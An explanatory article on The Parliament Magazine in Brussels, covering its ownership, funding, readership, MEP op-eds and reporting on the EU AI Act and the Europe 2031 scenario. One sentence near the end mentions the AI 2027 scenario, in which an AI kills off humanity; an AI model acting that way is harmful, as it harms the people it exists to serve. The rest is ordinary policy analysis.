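# The Parliament Magazine and its coverage of AI regulation in Brussels

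## The magazine, its owner and its readers

The Parliament Magazine, which now calls itself The Parliament, is an English-language magazine and website about European Union politics. It has been published in Brussels since 1995, fortnightly until September 2021 and monthly since then. Many of its contributors are members of the European Parliament (MEPs), whom it also covers. The European Parliament is directly elected and makes EU law together with the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. The laws MEPs have argued over in the magazine include the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

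The Parliament Magazine's website sorts articles by subject, such as EU institutions, economics and technology, and by type. The menu on its *Mobility* archive page lists news analysis, features, Q&As, opinion and a Friday newsletter. Partner content, the magazine's label for material published with a commercial or institutional partner, appears in the same list of headlines as other articles.

An older description on WBC-RTI.info's *The Parliament* page mentions an editorial board of MEPs and calls the title "the magazine for MEPs, by MEPs". The Parliament Magazine's current *About us* page lists no such board. It promises "impartial and in-depth coverage" and treats articles by politicians as contributed opinion alongside the staff's reporting. The page lists eight people on the editorial side, four of them reporters, and eleven who work on events and partnerships.

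### Who owns it

Dods, a British political publisher, owned The Parliament until the end of 2022, and some reference pages still name it as the owner. Dods Group had renamed itself Merit Group in 2021 and decided to concentrate on selling data. On 27 October 2022, Merit Group (2022) announced that it would sell its media, events and training business for £4.5 million to Political Holdings, a private company belonging to Lord Ashcroft. The sale included The Parliament, its sister magazines The House (Westminster) and Holyrood (Edinburgh), the news site PoliticsHome and several events. Together they had revenue of £9.3 million in the year to March 2022 and an adjusted operating profit (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of about £500,000. The announcement gives no separate figure for The Parliament. Merit kept Dods Political Intelligence, a subscription service, which may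 be one reason the Dods name is still associated with the magazine.

Ashcroft is a British-Belizean billionaire and pollster who once gave the Conservative Party more than £8 million, The Herald reported at the time of the sale. He had an interest in both the buyer, Political Holdings, and the seller, Merit. He was Merit's largest shareholder, with 42% as of June 2022, according to Press Gazette's *Lord Ashcroft’s Political Holdings to buy Politics Home* (2022). Angela Entwistle was a director of both companies. Stock-market rules therefore classed the sale as a related-party transaction, and Merit's other directors had to consult the company's adviser and state that they considered the terms fair to shareholders, which they did. Merit Group's *Completion of the Disposal of Dods Media Events and Training Operations* (2022) announced the sale's completion on 1 December. Political Holdings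 has traded as Total Politics Group since that month, with Mark Wallace as chief executive, according to Total Politics Group's *About Us* page.

None of this shows that the magazine has a political line. The group publishes a party-aligned site, ConservativeHome, but markets it to advertisers separately from The Parliament, which Total Politics Group's *Political Advertising* page lists among its "politically neutral" titles. When it announced the purchase, Political Holdings (2022) promised to keep "the political neutrality of the acquired brands". In a June 2024 interview with Press Gazette, Wallace said that the group's journalists were independent of outside influence and of him. By then the group had also agreed to sell advertising for LabourList, ConservativeHome's Labour counterpart, which the group does not own.

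These assurances come from the owner's side and would probably read much the same if they were untrue. The nearest thing to outside evidence is about a sister title, The House. The judges of the Paul Foot Award, a British prize for investigative journalism, highly commended it in 2024 for a freelance reporter's work on failings in children's mental health services, while the Conservatives were in government. The commendation is some evidence about the owner, but little evidence of how editors in Brussels choose their stories, which can be determined only from the articles themselves.

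### How it earns money

If The Parliament Magazine is funded like Total Politics Group as a whole, readers pay for only a small part of it. Press Gazette reported in 2024 that the group makes its money mainly from events and advertising, and that parliamentarians in Brussels get the print magazine free. Others can subscribe for £129 a year, with 10% off the first year, according to an undated page in the magazine's shop.

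Wallace told Press Gazette that the business increasingly sells "integrated campaigns", in which one sponsor buys a bundle of print advertisements, promotional articles, newsletter slots, website takeovers and events. The sponsor reaches a small audience with power over policy. Wallace also said that the pandemic had raised companies' interest in public affairs, above all in the technology and digital sectors. He was talking about the whole group, most of which is British, but technology companies also have the most at stake in a law on AI.

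Organisations can also buy a year's "PM+" membership, which The Parliament Magazine advertises as including invitations to closed-door briefings with policymakers and "interviews, op-eds, press releases and print coverage". (An op-ed is a signed opinion article by someone outside the editorial staff.) On its contact page, the magazine promises that the editorial team will never ask anyone to pay for an op-ed. The same page says that the commercial team sells contributions, which are labelled "COMMERCIAL CONTENT" in print or "PARTNER CONTENT" online. The promise is consistent with the membership offer if members' op-eds all carry one of these labels, but the membership page doesn't say whether they do. For unpaid op-eds, editors usually approach the writer, take only articles that have appeared nowhere else, want a person rather than an institution as the author, and check the facts.

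Events are the other large item. The magazine says it holds dozens a year, in Brussels, Strasbourg, Paris and other capitals, and its parent company also sells training courses. The best known event is the annual MEP Awards, held for the 22nd time on 30 June 2026 at the Albert Hall in Brussels. The Parliament Magazine (2026) thanks "partner organisations" on the awards site for supporting the ceremony. Euronews' *MEP awards* (2024) explains that the public nominates candidates and a panel of judges from fields such as journalism and human rights picks the winners from a shortlist.

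At that year's ceremony, Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the centrist Renew Europe group, shared the prize for MEP of the mandate, one week after Parliament had passed the AI Act. They had been the Act's rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft a committee's position on a bill and lead the negotiations on it. In 2026 Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), won the prize for digital policy and innovation, and Benifei won again, this time for trade, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The MEP Awards Winners 2026* (2026).

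The magazine's ties to the politicians it covers can be close. Maria Walsh, an Irish EPP member who co-hosted the 2026 ceremony, has won several of the awards and supplies the endorsement on the magazine's subscription page. A magazine can still report critically on politicians it gives prizes to, but readers should know about the prizes.

### Who reads it

The publisher says the magazine's print edition goes to all MEPs, leading Commission officials, the member states' permanent representations, foreign missions to the EU, public affairs consultancies and industry, with further copies in cafés, bars and hotels around the European Quarter. This describes distribution and does not show how many recipients read the magazine. Neither the page describing the distribution nor the group's advertising page gives an audited circulation figure.

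Independent evidence comes from a poll that a public relations firm, now called Burson, has commissioned since 2016. The 2017 edition is the most informative because its full tables are public. The polling company ComRes (2017) asked 229 people in and around the EU institutions how often they used each of about twenty outlets for EU news. Only 12% read The Parliament Magazine at least once a week, compared with 62% for Politico. The figure was 22% among MEPs and 3% (about two of 64 people) among staff of the EU institutions.

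The magazine was fortnightly at the time, so weekly readership understates its reach. About 61% of MEPs and 26% of EU staff read it at least once a month. By either measure, it reached a far larger share of MEPs than of EU staff. A third of all respondents never read it.

ComRes also asked which outlets influenced people's day-to-day work. Overall, 13% of respondents called the magazine very or fairly influential, compared with 22% of MEPs and 8% of EU staff. Later editions of the survey repeated the question, and Press Gazette, MediaPost's *Politico Seen As Top New Source By EU Decision-Makers* and Burson's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023) reported the results.

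| Edition | Respondents | MEPs among them | EU staff among them | Call the magazine influential | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 229 | 75 | 64 | 13% | ComRes |
| Probably 2018 | 230 | 76 | 43 | 22% | Press Gazette |
| 2022 | 213 | 16 | 81 | 25% | MediaPost |
| 2023 | 170 | 20 | 60 | 24% | Burson |

The rise after 2017 may not be real, because the 2017 figure may not be comparable with the later ones. More than a third of the 2017 respondents answered "don't know" or skipped the question, and ComRes counted them in the total. It isn't clear from the later summaries how such respondents were counted. A change in who answered doesn't easily explain the rise, since MEPs were the magazine's best audience in 2017 and their share of respondents then fell. The magazine's rank is consistent across the editions. In 2023 Politico and The Economist each scored 74%, and The Parliament Magazine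 came one point behind YouTube.

Burson presented another edition of the poll in Brussels on 28 May 2025, but its notice, *EU Media Poll 2025 Launch* (2025), contains no results, and the 2023 figure is already more than three years old. The 2017 tables include 31 respondents in IT and telecommunications, of whom about three read the magazine weekly, but this sample is too small to support conclusions about people who work on technology.

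### The law it covered

Like other EU laws, the AI Act began with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, in April 2021. It takes a risk-based approach, regulating uses of AI according to the harm they might do. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page, the law bans a few uses. "High-risk" systems, which could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, have to meet strict requirements on matters such as testing and training data. Systems that might mislead people, for instance by producing deepfakes, have to meet transparency requirements. Most other systems, such as spam filters, may be used as long as they comply with existing law.

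Parliament and the Council each had to settle a position before they could negotiate. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, narrowing the definition of AI, excluding military and national security uses, and adding provisions on AI that can serve many purposes. This last issue became more important as chatbots spread. Benifei and Tudorache steered Parliament's position of June 2023 through two committees working jointly. It contained layered rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. During the negotiations people mostly called them "foundation models". Parliament also rewrote the list of banned uses and wanted some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

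Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. They met in June, July, September, October and December 2023, and reached a deal on 9 December. The agreed text bans more practices than the Commission had proposed. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, with extra rules for the most capable ones, which could pose a "systemic risk". Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties were due to phase in over about two years, starting with the bans.

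Part of that timetable has since changed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, far more than on the original law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the new dates. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into products as a safety component on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable labels to the content they generate.

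The amendment also added a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave companies the same December 2026 deadline to comply. One of its two rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The other, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, stressed that the law's basic structure had survived. When they spoke, the Council had not yet formally adopted the amendment, and most of the Act's other provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

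## What lawmakers and paying partners argued in its pages

Many op-eds in The Parliament Magazine try to influence a negotiation that is still going on. The author often has a formal role in it, as rapporteur or as shadow rapporteur, the MEP who follows a text for another political group. The op-ed sets out what the author wants before colleagues and officials have to decide, and most MEPs read the magazine at least monthly, according to the 2017 poll. A short author line gives the writer's country, party group and role, which readers need because the writer is often negotiating the law as well as explaining it.

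On some subjects the editors published both sides. On 19 October 2021 The Parliament Magazine ran articles by Nikolaj Villumsen, the left-wing rapporteur on protecting workers from asbestos, and Cindy Franssen, the EPP's shadow rapporteur. It had published a similar pair on mobile roaming the day before, and in December it published another on trade barriers inside the single market.

### Maydell's case against bans

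Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian EPP member, published the op-ed *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence?* on 20 April 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act and three weeks before the lead rapporteurs presented their draft to MEPs. Her author line lists her as rapporteur for the industry, research and energy committee. That committee only advised the two committees in charge of the bill, so she had to persuade people outside her own committee.

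Maydell welcomes the Commission's proposal, especially its risk-based approach. She expects the right balance between freedom and supervision to build trust in European AI, which would help the technology spread. She criticizes unnamed people who want to prohibit AI "by fear mongering". She writes that no responsible political group wants powerful systems used without strong safeguards, so the disagreement is about means. She argues that prohibiting technology "seldom works as anticipated" and prefers transparency and clear guidelines. She says the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave the same answer when Maydell asked her about bans at a hearing.

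Maydell's argument against bans is the weakest part of the article. She gives no example of a ban that failed. Transparency is a natural remedy for the social network whose internal documents Haugen disclosed, because outsiders couldn't see what the company knew. It does less for someone whose face the police scan in a public square, who may know exactly how the system works and still be unable to avoid it. Maydell also endorses the risk-based approach with its "prohibition of certain practices", so she can't have opposed every ban. She was probably against lengthening the list of prohibited practices, but she doesn't name the additions she had in mind.

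The article describes Haugen, in square brackets, as a "Wikipedia whistleblower", but she came from Facebook. Square brackets usually mark an editor's insertion, so the magazine probably introduced the error, not Maydell. The article also calls the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "General Data Privacy Regulation". The magazine promises to fact-check op-eds but missed both errors, neither of which affects Maydell's argument.

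### Her requests and the final Act

Maydell's main complaint was that the Commission asked a lot of companies and offered them too little help, especially start-ups and other small firms. Her requests are mostly general aims without draft wording. Comparing them with the Act as adopted in 2024 can show whether the law changed in the direction she wanted, but not whether she influenced it, because governments, trade associations and other MEPs were pressing for many of the same changes.

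Maydell wanted a "clear and more concise" definition of AI, and clear oversight of any later change to it. The Commission had proposed to define AI as software built with any technique on an annexed list, which ran from machine learning to ordinary statistical methods. The Commission would have been able to update the list itself. Parliament's lead negotiators at first took the opposite approach to Maydell's. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reported that the draft MEPs debated on 11 May 2022 relied on the broadest possible definition.

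By June 2023 Parliament had settled on a different definition. Tudorache said in a plenary debate that all the political groups had agreed on one in line with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies (European Parliament, 2023). The final Act uses a close variant, which covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act drops the list of techniques and the Commission's power to revise it, so changing the definition now requires an amendment to the law. Maydell therefore got the oversight she wanted, but it is less certain that she got clarity, since the Commission later had to publish guidelines on what the definition means.

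Regulatory sandboxes are schemes in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Maydell thought the proposed version "too cumbersome" to be useful. The Commission's proposal let member states decide whether to set one up, but the 2024 Act requires each country to have at least one. Small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs, and application procedures are supposed to be simple. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. On paper this is close to what Maydell asked for, but how cumbersome a sandbox is in practice will depend on the national authority that runs it.

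The Act also gives small firms a simplified form for technical documentation and lower maximum fines. Maydell asked for "high but realistic" data standards. The Commission's text required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any large dataset meets. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". The cybersecurity rules changed less. Both versions require an "appropriate" level of protection and leave most of the detail to technical standards.

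Maydell also wanted the law to anticipate changes in AI technology and "the power of AI". The final Act does this partly through its rules for general-purpose models, which her article, written seven months before ChatGPT came out, doesn't mention.

The law moved away from her position on bans. In May 2023 the two lead committees voted 84 to 7 for a negotiating position that included bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, according to the European Parliament. Some of this survived the trilogues in narrower form. The Commission had proposed prohibiting four practices, and the 2024 Act prohibits eight. One addition is the untargeted scraping of facial images from CCTV footage to build recognition databases, a ban the European Parliament highlighted after the final vote. Another is emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical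 and safety reasons. Police may still use live facial recognition in public in a few situations, so supporters of bans didn't get everything they wanted either.

Maydell's closing warning, that the EU tends to write laws and then neglect to implement and enforce them, has held up better than the rest of the article.

### McNamara on simplification

Four years later, the lack of preparation was the reason for amending the Act. Michael McNamara's *Ireland's digital moment* (2026) appeared on 2 July, sixteen days after Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI. McNamara, one of the two rapporteurs for the Omnibus, wrote it for the magazine's guide to Ireland's presidency of the Council.

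McNamara defends the delay to the high-risk rules by arguing that industry couldn't reasonably comply with them yet. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies hadn't finished. Member states weren't ready either.

McNamara is much less happy with the method. An omnibus changes several existing laws in one package, often quickly, and the Commission proposed this one without an impact assessment. He thinks such packages can "quietly erode hard-won protections" under pressure from lobbyists, while their supporters talk about cutting red tape. He writes that the result is sometimes "just weaker", not simpler. He raised the same concern in *eolas*, an Irish magazine, which describes him as an independent. The Parliament Magazine identifies him with Renew Europe, the group he sits with in Parliament. Both descriptions are correct,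 but readers who see only the second would think him a more conventional party politician than he is.

McNamara and Maydell largely agree on help for small firms. McNamara counts simpler documentation and wider access to sandboxes among the deal's gains, and says both now extend to companies somewhat above the usual size limit. The need to widen access again in 2026 suggests that the 2024 text had not fully met Maydell's concern.

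They seem to disagree most about bans. McNamara is proudest of the deal's ban on "nudification" tools, which remove the clothing from pictures of real people, mostly women and girls. He doesn't mention Maydell's article, but this ban is a good test of her preference for transparency. Labelling an image as artificial may keep viewers from being misled, but it does little for the woman in the picture, who suffers much of the harm even if everybody knows the image is fake. Maydell could reply that she objected to banning a technology, and that this ban covers only one abusive use of it. If so, they disagree less about principle than about how many uses are bad enough to ban.

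McNamara negotiated the deal he was judging, and he leaves out what may be the best objection to it. Laura Caroli, who worked on negotiating the original Act, uses the example of hiring software in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. If a company puts such a system on the market before the postponed deadline, the system may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless the company substantially alters it. A longer delay therefore lets more systems escape the rules for good and gives companies a reason to launch early. The article's other critics include Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP.

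Arba Kokalari, McNamara's EPP co-rapporteur, argued for simplification more warmly. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she said that companies needed to know whether they were high-risk, and that the EU should not "punish" firms for adding innovative AI features to safe products. She was concerned about overlap between the AI Act and older product-safety laws. The final deal partly addressed this by exempting machinery from the Act's direct effect. McNamara calls this a "safeguarded compromise" but doesn't explain the safeguards.

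McNamara addresses the rest of his op-ed to the Irish government. A wider Digital Omnibus, still under negotiation when he wrote, would change the EU's rules on privacy, data and cybersecurity. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of most of the largest technology companies, and its data protection authority supervises many of them. McNamara thinks this closeness gives Ireland useful knowledge and also obliges it to show independence. He wants the government to separate measures that serve citizens from those that serve shareholders. His appeal would be stronger if he had said which proposed changes belong in each group.

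### Whether the op-eds lean one way

In *A European recipe for tech sovereignty* (2025), Michal Kobosko, a Polish Renew member, calls Europe a "digital colony" that imports four-fifths of its digital infrastructure and technology. He wants the EU to adopt Eurostack, a plan to build every layer of digital technology under European standards, from basic infrastructure to consumer applications. While Maydell and McNamara argue over how strict the rules should be, Kobosko is worried about who controls the technology, a problem that neither stricter nor looser rules would solve alone.

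The magazine also publishes writers from outside Parliament, as in its AI issue of October 2024. In *Europe’s AI sector needs both more and less regulation*, Varg Folkman (2024) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, called for strict enforcement of competition rules against American technology firms and less red tape for European ones. Axel Thévenet (2024), in *Why the EU's digital sovereignty hangs in the balance*, called for joint investment to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Introducing the issue in *The Parliament's latest print issue is out*, deputy editor William Noah Glucroft credited laws such as the AI Act with giving the EU an edge in keeping technology giants in check, and summed up the op-eds as arguing that regulations "need to be as smart as the AI they govern". Hardly anyone would disagree with that summary, and it hides how far apart Folkman's two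 demands are politically.

The three op-eds by MEPs discussed here, two on AI law and one on tech sovereignty, all come from the centre-right EPP or the centrist Renew. The arguments lean less clearly in that political direction, since McNamara is openly suspicious of industry lobbying. Neither he nor Maydell discusses whether very capable models might cause a catastrophe or escape human control.

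Three articles in more than four years are too few to show that the editors prefer one side. Greens and Social Democrats appear in The Parliament Magazine on other subjects. It published Henrike Hahn, a German Green, and Udo Bullmann, a German Social Democrat, on their country's new government in December 2021, and interviewed Lagodinsky about democracy in May 2022.

Benifei, the Act's Social Democrat co-rapporteur, used a different magazine, *The European Files*, to answer the complaint that the Act holds back innovation. *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI* argues that the complaint persists because it is easy to illustrate with two or three very successful companies that grew up without regulation. Accidents and violations of users' rights are part of the same history, it argues, but make a less appealing story. Publishing this article beside Maydell's op-ed would have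 given readers a debate, because she writes about the burden on companies and says very little about the people whom AI systems might harm.

### Partner content

On one archive page of The Parliament Magazine, covering 26 November to 7 December 2021, eight of the 24 items are labelled as partner content. Contributors to those eight include an animal-medicine trade association, the Open Society European Policy Institute and the president of Kazakhstan.

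The label appears on 45 of the 168 items, or about 27%, on seven archive pages from 2021, 2022 and 2024. The count per 24-item page ranges from two, on a page that covers Christmas 2021, to ten, in May 2022. The pages aren't a random sample, so the average is only a rough guide. Page headings don't help distinguish the two kinds of article. The Parliament Magazine lists 24 items from May and June 2024 under the heading "Partner Content", but only six of them have the label.

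Two of the eight items from late 2021 pair an MEP with an outside interest. Eva Kaili, then a Greek Social Democrat MEP, appears with an executive of the drug company Biogen on digital health. Peter Liese, a German EPP member, appears with Axel Eggert, the head of the European steel association EUROFER, on the outcome of the COP26 climate summit. The Parliament Magazine also paired Cyrus Engerer with the European Brain Council in November 2021 and Sara Cerdas with Bristol Myers Squibb in May 2022. The listings don't show who paid for these items, and nothing in them suggests that the MEPs received money.

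AI itself is hard to find in this material. None of the labelled headlines or summaries on the seven pages mentions it, although several items deal with nearby subjects:

- In October 2021, while the EU was negotiating new laws for online platforms, The Parliament Magazine carried a partner item on regulating them, which recommended using "the tools it already has".
- In May 2022 The Parliament Magazine carried one on a study of digital skills, launched at an event that Huawei organised with the consultancy EY and the association ALL DIGITAL.
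- In February 2023 The Parliament Magazine listed one on cloud computing and mobility directly above an article on gaps in the AI Act's protection of migrants.
- In September 2024, among the articles of the AI issue, The Parliament Magazine listed one warning that regulation could threaten European leadership in technologies "like 5G and digital audio".

Only the Huawei item has named organisations in its listing, and those are the organisers of the event, who may not have paid for the article. The September 2024 item is the most relevant to AI policy, because opponents of the AI Act also used its general argument about regulation and competitiveness. Readers can't tell from the listing who is making that argument.

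The format can reasonably be defended because it makes some lobbying public. Companies and trade bodies will lobby MEPs anyway, mostly in meetings closed to the public. Opponents can read and answer a published article, and readers can see from the label that a partner was involved. When an MEP shares a byline with a drug company, that connection is public too. Charities and public bodies also use the format.

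The trouble is that the buyer also gets a place beside lawmakers, in a magazine that lawmakers read, and sometimes a lawmaker's name on the same article. The steel industry is an example. Liese was Parliament's rapporteur on reforming the EU's carbon market when he appeared with Eggert in December 2021. The following May, the magazine carried another partner item, in which Eggert warned that 30,000 jobs were at risk unless MEPs fixed the same reform in their June vote. There is no sign that either item changed the law. But a campaign group without a budget for partner content would have had to wait for an editor to accept its op-ed.

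The label also omits the partner's name, which is what readers most need to know. In June 2024 The Parliament Magazine listed a partner item headed "Bogus thinktanks and transparency evasion at the European Parliament", with no summary, author or sponsor beside it. Printing the sponsor's name next to the label would easily fix this.

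## How its journalists reported the AI Act and the risks of AI

The magazine's earliest known reporting on the AI Act dates from 25 January 2023, when Parliament was still working out its position. This section draws on the full text of one article, a 2026 feature about a scenario called Europe 2031, and on the headlines and summaries of nine others. These sources show what the magazine treated as the danger in each case, but usually not whom it quoted.

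### Migration and the border databases

In its January 2023 article, The Parliament Magazine asked whether the Act lacked safeguards on migration. It described the article as being about an exemption under which the authorities might use some high-risk technologies when dealing with migrants.

The Commission's proposal classed many uses of AI in migration as high-risk, including lie detectors, tools that estimate whether a traveller poses a security risk, and software that helps officials decide asylum and visa claims. But Article 83 exempted AI that forms part of the EU's large databases on borders, visas, asylum and crime, provided it was in use within a year of the Act starting to apply. That AI would come under the Act only if a change in the laws governing those databases significantly altered its design or purpose. The magazine's summary doesn't name the exemption, but it most likely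 refers to this one.

These databases hold the fingerprints and facial images of millions of people from outside the EU, so the exemption would have covered some of the largest systems in the field. The practical argument for it was that the EU was still building several of the databases under older laws, and new requirements could have caused delays. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, argued more broadly in *A clear and present danger* that the proposal covered some technologies too weakly and left others out, putting migrants and refugees at even greater risk of rights violations.

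The 2024 Act replaced the exemption with a long delay. AI in these databases that comes into use before August 2027 has until the end of 2030 to comply. Critics still think the Act protects migrants less than everybody else. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, argues that the Act adds some safeguards but does not protect fundamental rights well enough. The contributor reads the Act's definition of AI as covering only machine learning, which would exclude a border algorithm that follows fixed rules.

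The Protect Not Surveil coalition goes further in a statement on the website of the digital rights group Access Now. It describes a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities, and blames pressure from member states and from the law enforcement and security industry lobbies. The coalition is right that these authorities get special treatment. For example, they register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not borders. But the coalition's claim that the Act exempts them from its "most important rules and safeguards" is too strong for migration, because a system that helps decide asylum claims still has to meet the high-risk requirements on data quality, testing and human oversight.

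The Parliament Magazine also covered human oversight. On 14 March 2023, it reported new research showing that people don't always learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, under a headline calling for the Act to require tests of oversight. Outside researchers may have written the article, since the headline reads like an op-ed's and the site didn't yet label op-eds. The finding matters because the Act relies on human overseers to catch a system's mistakes. It requires developers to make overseers aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, but an asylum official may know about this bias and still follow the machine's bad advice. The final Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often that happens.

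Five days earlier, the magazine had run an article about the opposite concern, that poor access to data was keeping AI from improving energy production in Europe.

### The trilogues, the vote and the code of practice

Web searches found no reporting by the magazine on the 2023 trilogues, Parliament's vote of March 2024, the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models or the Digital Omnibus, although nobody searched separately for the vote. This is weak evidence that the magazine ignored them, because the archive listings consulted omit the eighteen months from mid-March 2023 and the twenty months from mid-October 2024, when nearly all of the events took place.

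Other outlets' reporting gives an idea of what there was to cover. In an interview before the October 2023 trilogue, Tudorache, one of the Act's two rapporteurs, described three remaining obstacles (Fleming-Jones, 2023, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, Euronews). The institutions disagreed about foundation models, about who would govern the system, and about the exemptions from the bans that the Council wanted for law enforcement. The dispute over exemptions was about rights, and the one over foundation models was soon also about competitiveness, because in November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Their governments were worried about European start-ups such as Mistral, while supporters of binding rules feared what the most capable models might do.

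### The 2024 articles on AI in public life

Around the time of its October 2024 AI issue, The Parliament Magazine published four articles on AI that it did not label as op-eds or partner content. Two of them are about people AI has already harmed.

The first, on 2 October, reported that AI-generated pornography had disproportionately affected women in politics. Its headline presents this as a danger to democracy as well as to the women, presumably because the abuse can drive women out of public life. The AI Act of 2024 only required deepfakes to be labelled. A separate EU directive on violence against women, adopted that May, required member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but it didn't ban the tools used to make them. The ban that McNamara was proud of came in 2026, so the magazine had identified a gap in the Act well before lawmakers closed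 it.

The other, published on 11 October, was about what the EU could learn from "the Dutch algorithm scandal". This is presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. One of the authority's risk-scoring models used Dutch citizenship as a factor. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In its summary, the magazine warns that biased algorithms could "reinforce discrimination in public services" as governments use more AI. The affair is a good example of this risk because the harm has already happened.

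The remaining two articles covered AI's industrial and resource needs. One, published on 30 September, discussed whether microchip supply chains were the key to Europe's competitiveness in AI, and described the tension between the United States and China as an opening for the EU. The other, published on 4 October, discussed whether the EU could expand AI and still keep its climate commitments. That question became harder in 2026, when a group of researchers proposed that Europe build data centres on a much larger scale.

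### The Europe 2031 scenario

In June 2026, a group of European AI researchers released Europe 2031, a fictional scenario of nearly 20,000 words. On 26 June, Schaefer (2026) wrote in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that it had gone viral and become "the talk of the town" in Brussels tech circles.

The story begins in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a model, and an epilogue takes it to June 2034. It follows two Europeans. One works on AI policy at the Commission and can't get her superiors to take the technology seriously. The other moves to Silicon Valley and becomes very successful with an AI start-up. In 2031 the US vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany and tells them to give the United States control over ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, or lose access to American computing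 power. The EU gives in and, in Schaefer's summary, becomes a permanent "vassal".

The doomsday in the headline is political. *Europe 2031* ends with Europe losing its tech sovereignty, meaning its ability to build and run key technology without depending on foreign states or firms. Nobody dies in the scenario, and no AI system escapes human control. People in the field usually use "doomsday" to mean something closer to one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario from 2025, in which an AI kills off humanity.

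The plot depends on Europe's shortage of data centres, whose capacity the industry measures by the electrical power they can draw. Europe is about 16 gigawatts behind the United States when the scenario starts and more than 200 gigawatts behind when it ends. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Schaefer, this gap leaves Europe unable to run key systems on its own, which is why the American threat works.

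The gap alone doesn't establish that, however. Suppose the United States started with 20 gigawatts and Europe with 4, and both then grew twelve and a half times. The gap would rise from 16 to 200 gigawatts, but Europe would still have a fifth of America's capacity, and it would have 50 gigawatts of its own. The threat depends on how much capacity Europe controls and how much its hospitals, banks and governments need. Schaefer's article gives neither figure. It also presents the two numbers together as technical detail, although the second is a forecast from a work of fiction.

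Daan Juijn, research director of the Arq Foundation and one of the people behind the project, thinks it succeeded because it "plays into an existing sentiment" about Brussels. The scenario recommends that Europe deregulate everything connected with building data centres and work with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft on American-owned ones in Europe. Inviting American companies in seems an odd response to dependence on America, but Juijn argues that few European firms can build at that scale and that, in the worst case, Europe could cut the power to a data centre on its own soil.

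Zach Meyers, research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, told Schaefer that putting public money into such partnerships would give Europe "a false sense of security". His argument seems the stronger one. Europe could switch off an American data centre, but it would lose the computing power it was trying to protect. The threat might deter Washington, because the owners would have billions at stake, but it wouldn't keep European services running in a long dispute, particularly if the United States also stopped supplying chips and software.

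Meyers would rather build on what Europe already does well: lithography, chip packaging and specialised AI models. In the scenario, the United States takes Europe's lithography, which may be an argument against this approach. Being indispensable in one technology gives Europe leverage, but it also gives others a reason to coerce it. Whether Europe could refuse would depend on how long each side could do without the other. That is hard to judge from a story in which the EU simply gives in.

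Risto Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected on different grounds, saying that Europe shouldn't copy the American model of giant cloud companies and "huge, autonomous models" because of "the safety consequences". He also thought the scenario ignored good news, such as the code of practice for large models and progress on the "28th regime", a proposed EU-wide legal framework for businesses.

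AI safety comes up in the article as a complaint about what the scenario leaves out. The scenario does argue that Europe can make AI safer worldwide only by competing at the frontier, though Schaefer notes that this appears only in the FAQ. The argument deserved more room, because it raises the most important disagreement in the piece. A European company at the frontier might set a better example, or it might just be another competitor rushing to keep up. Uuk's alternative is to influence American companies through regulation, which works as long as they want to sell in Europe and their government lets them. The article doesn't follow the argument this far. It also never explains what the safety consequences might be, so a reader new to the subject could finish it without learning why anyone fears these models.

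Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe called it unfair to describe EU policymakers as out of touch, though he saw "a small drop of truth" in the claim that Brussels and Silicon Valley communicate poorly. He said Commission staff may not be engineers, but they understand the technology well.

### The reporter's own conclusions

Schaefer gives the critics a fair amount of space, but his own conclusions are closer to the scenario's. He writes that Europe's challenge with AI is "cultural, not technical". After talking to around a dozen people who work on European AI policy, he finds that the cultural divide "still holds water", with some caveats. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface partly supports his view. She said that European policy debate had dismissed competition at the frontier too quickly, without admitting how big a bet that was.

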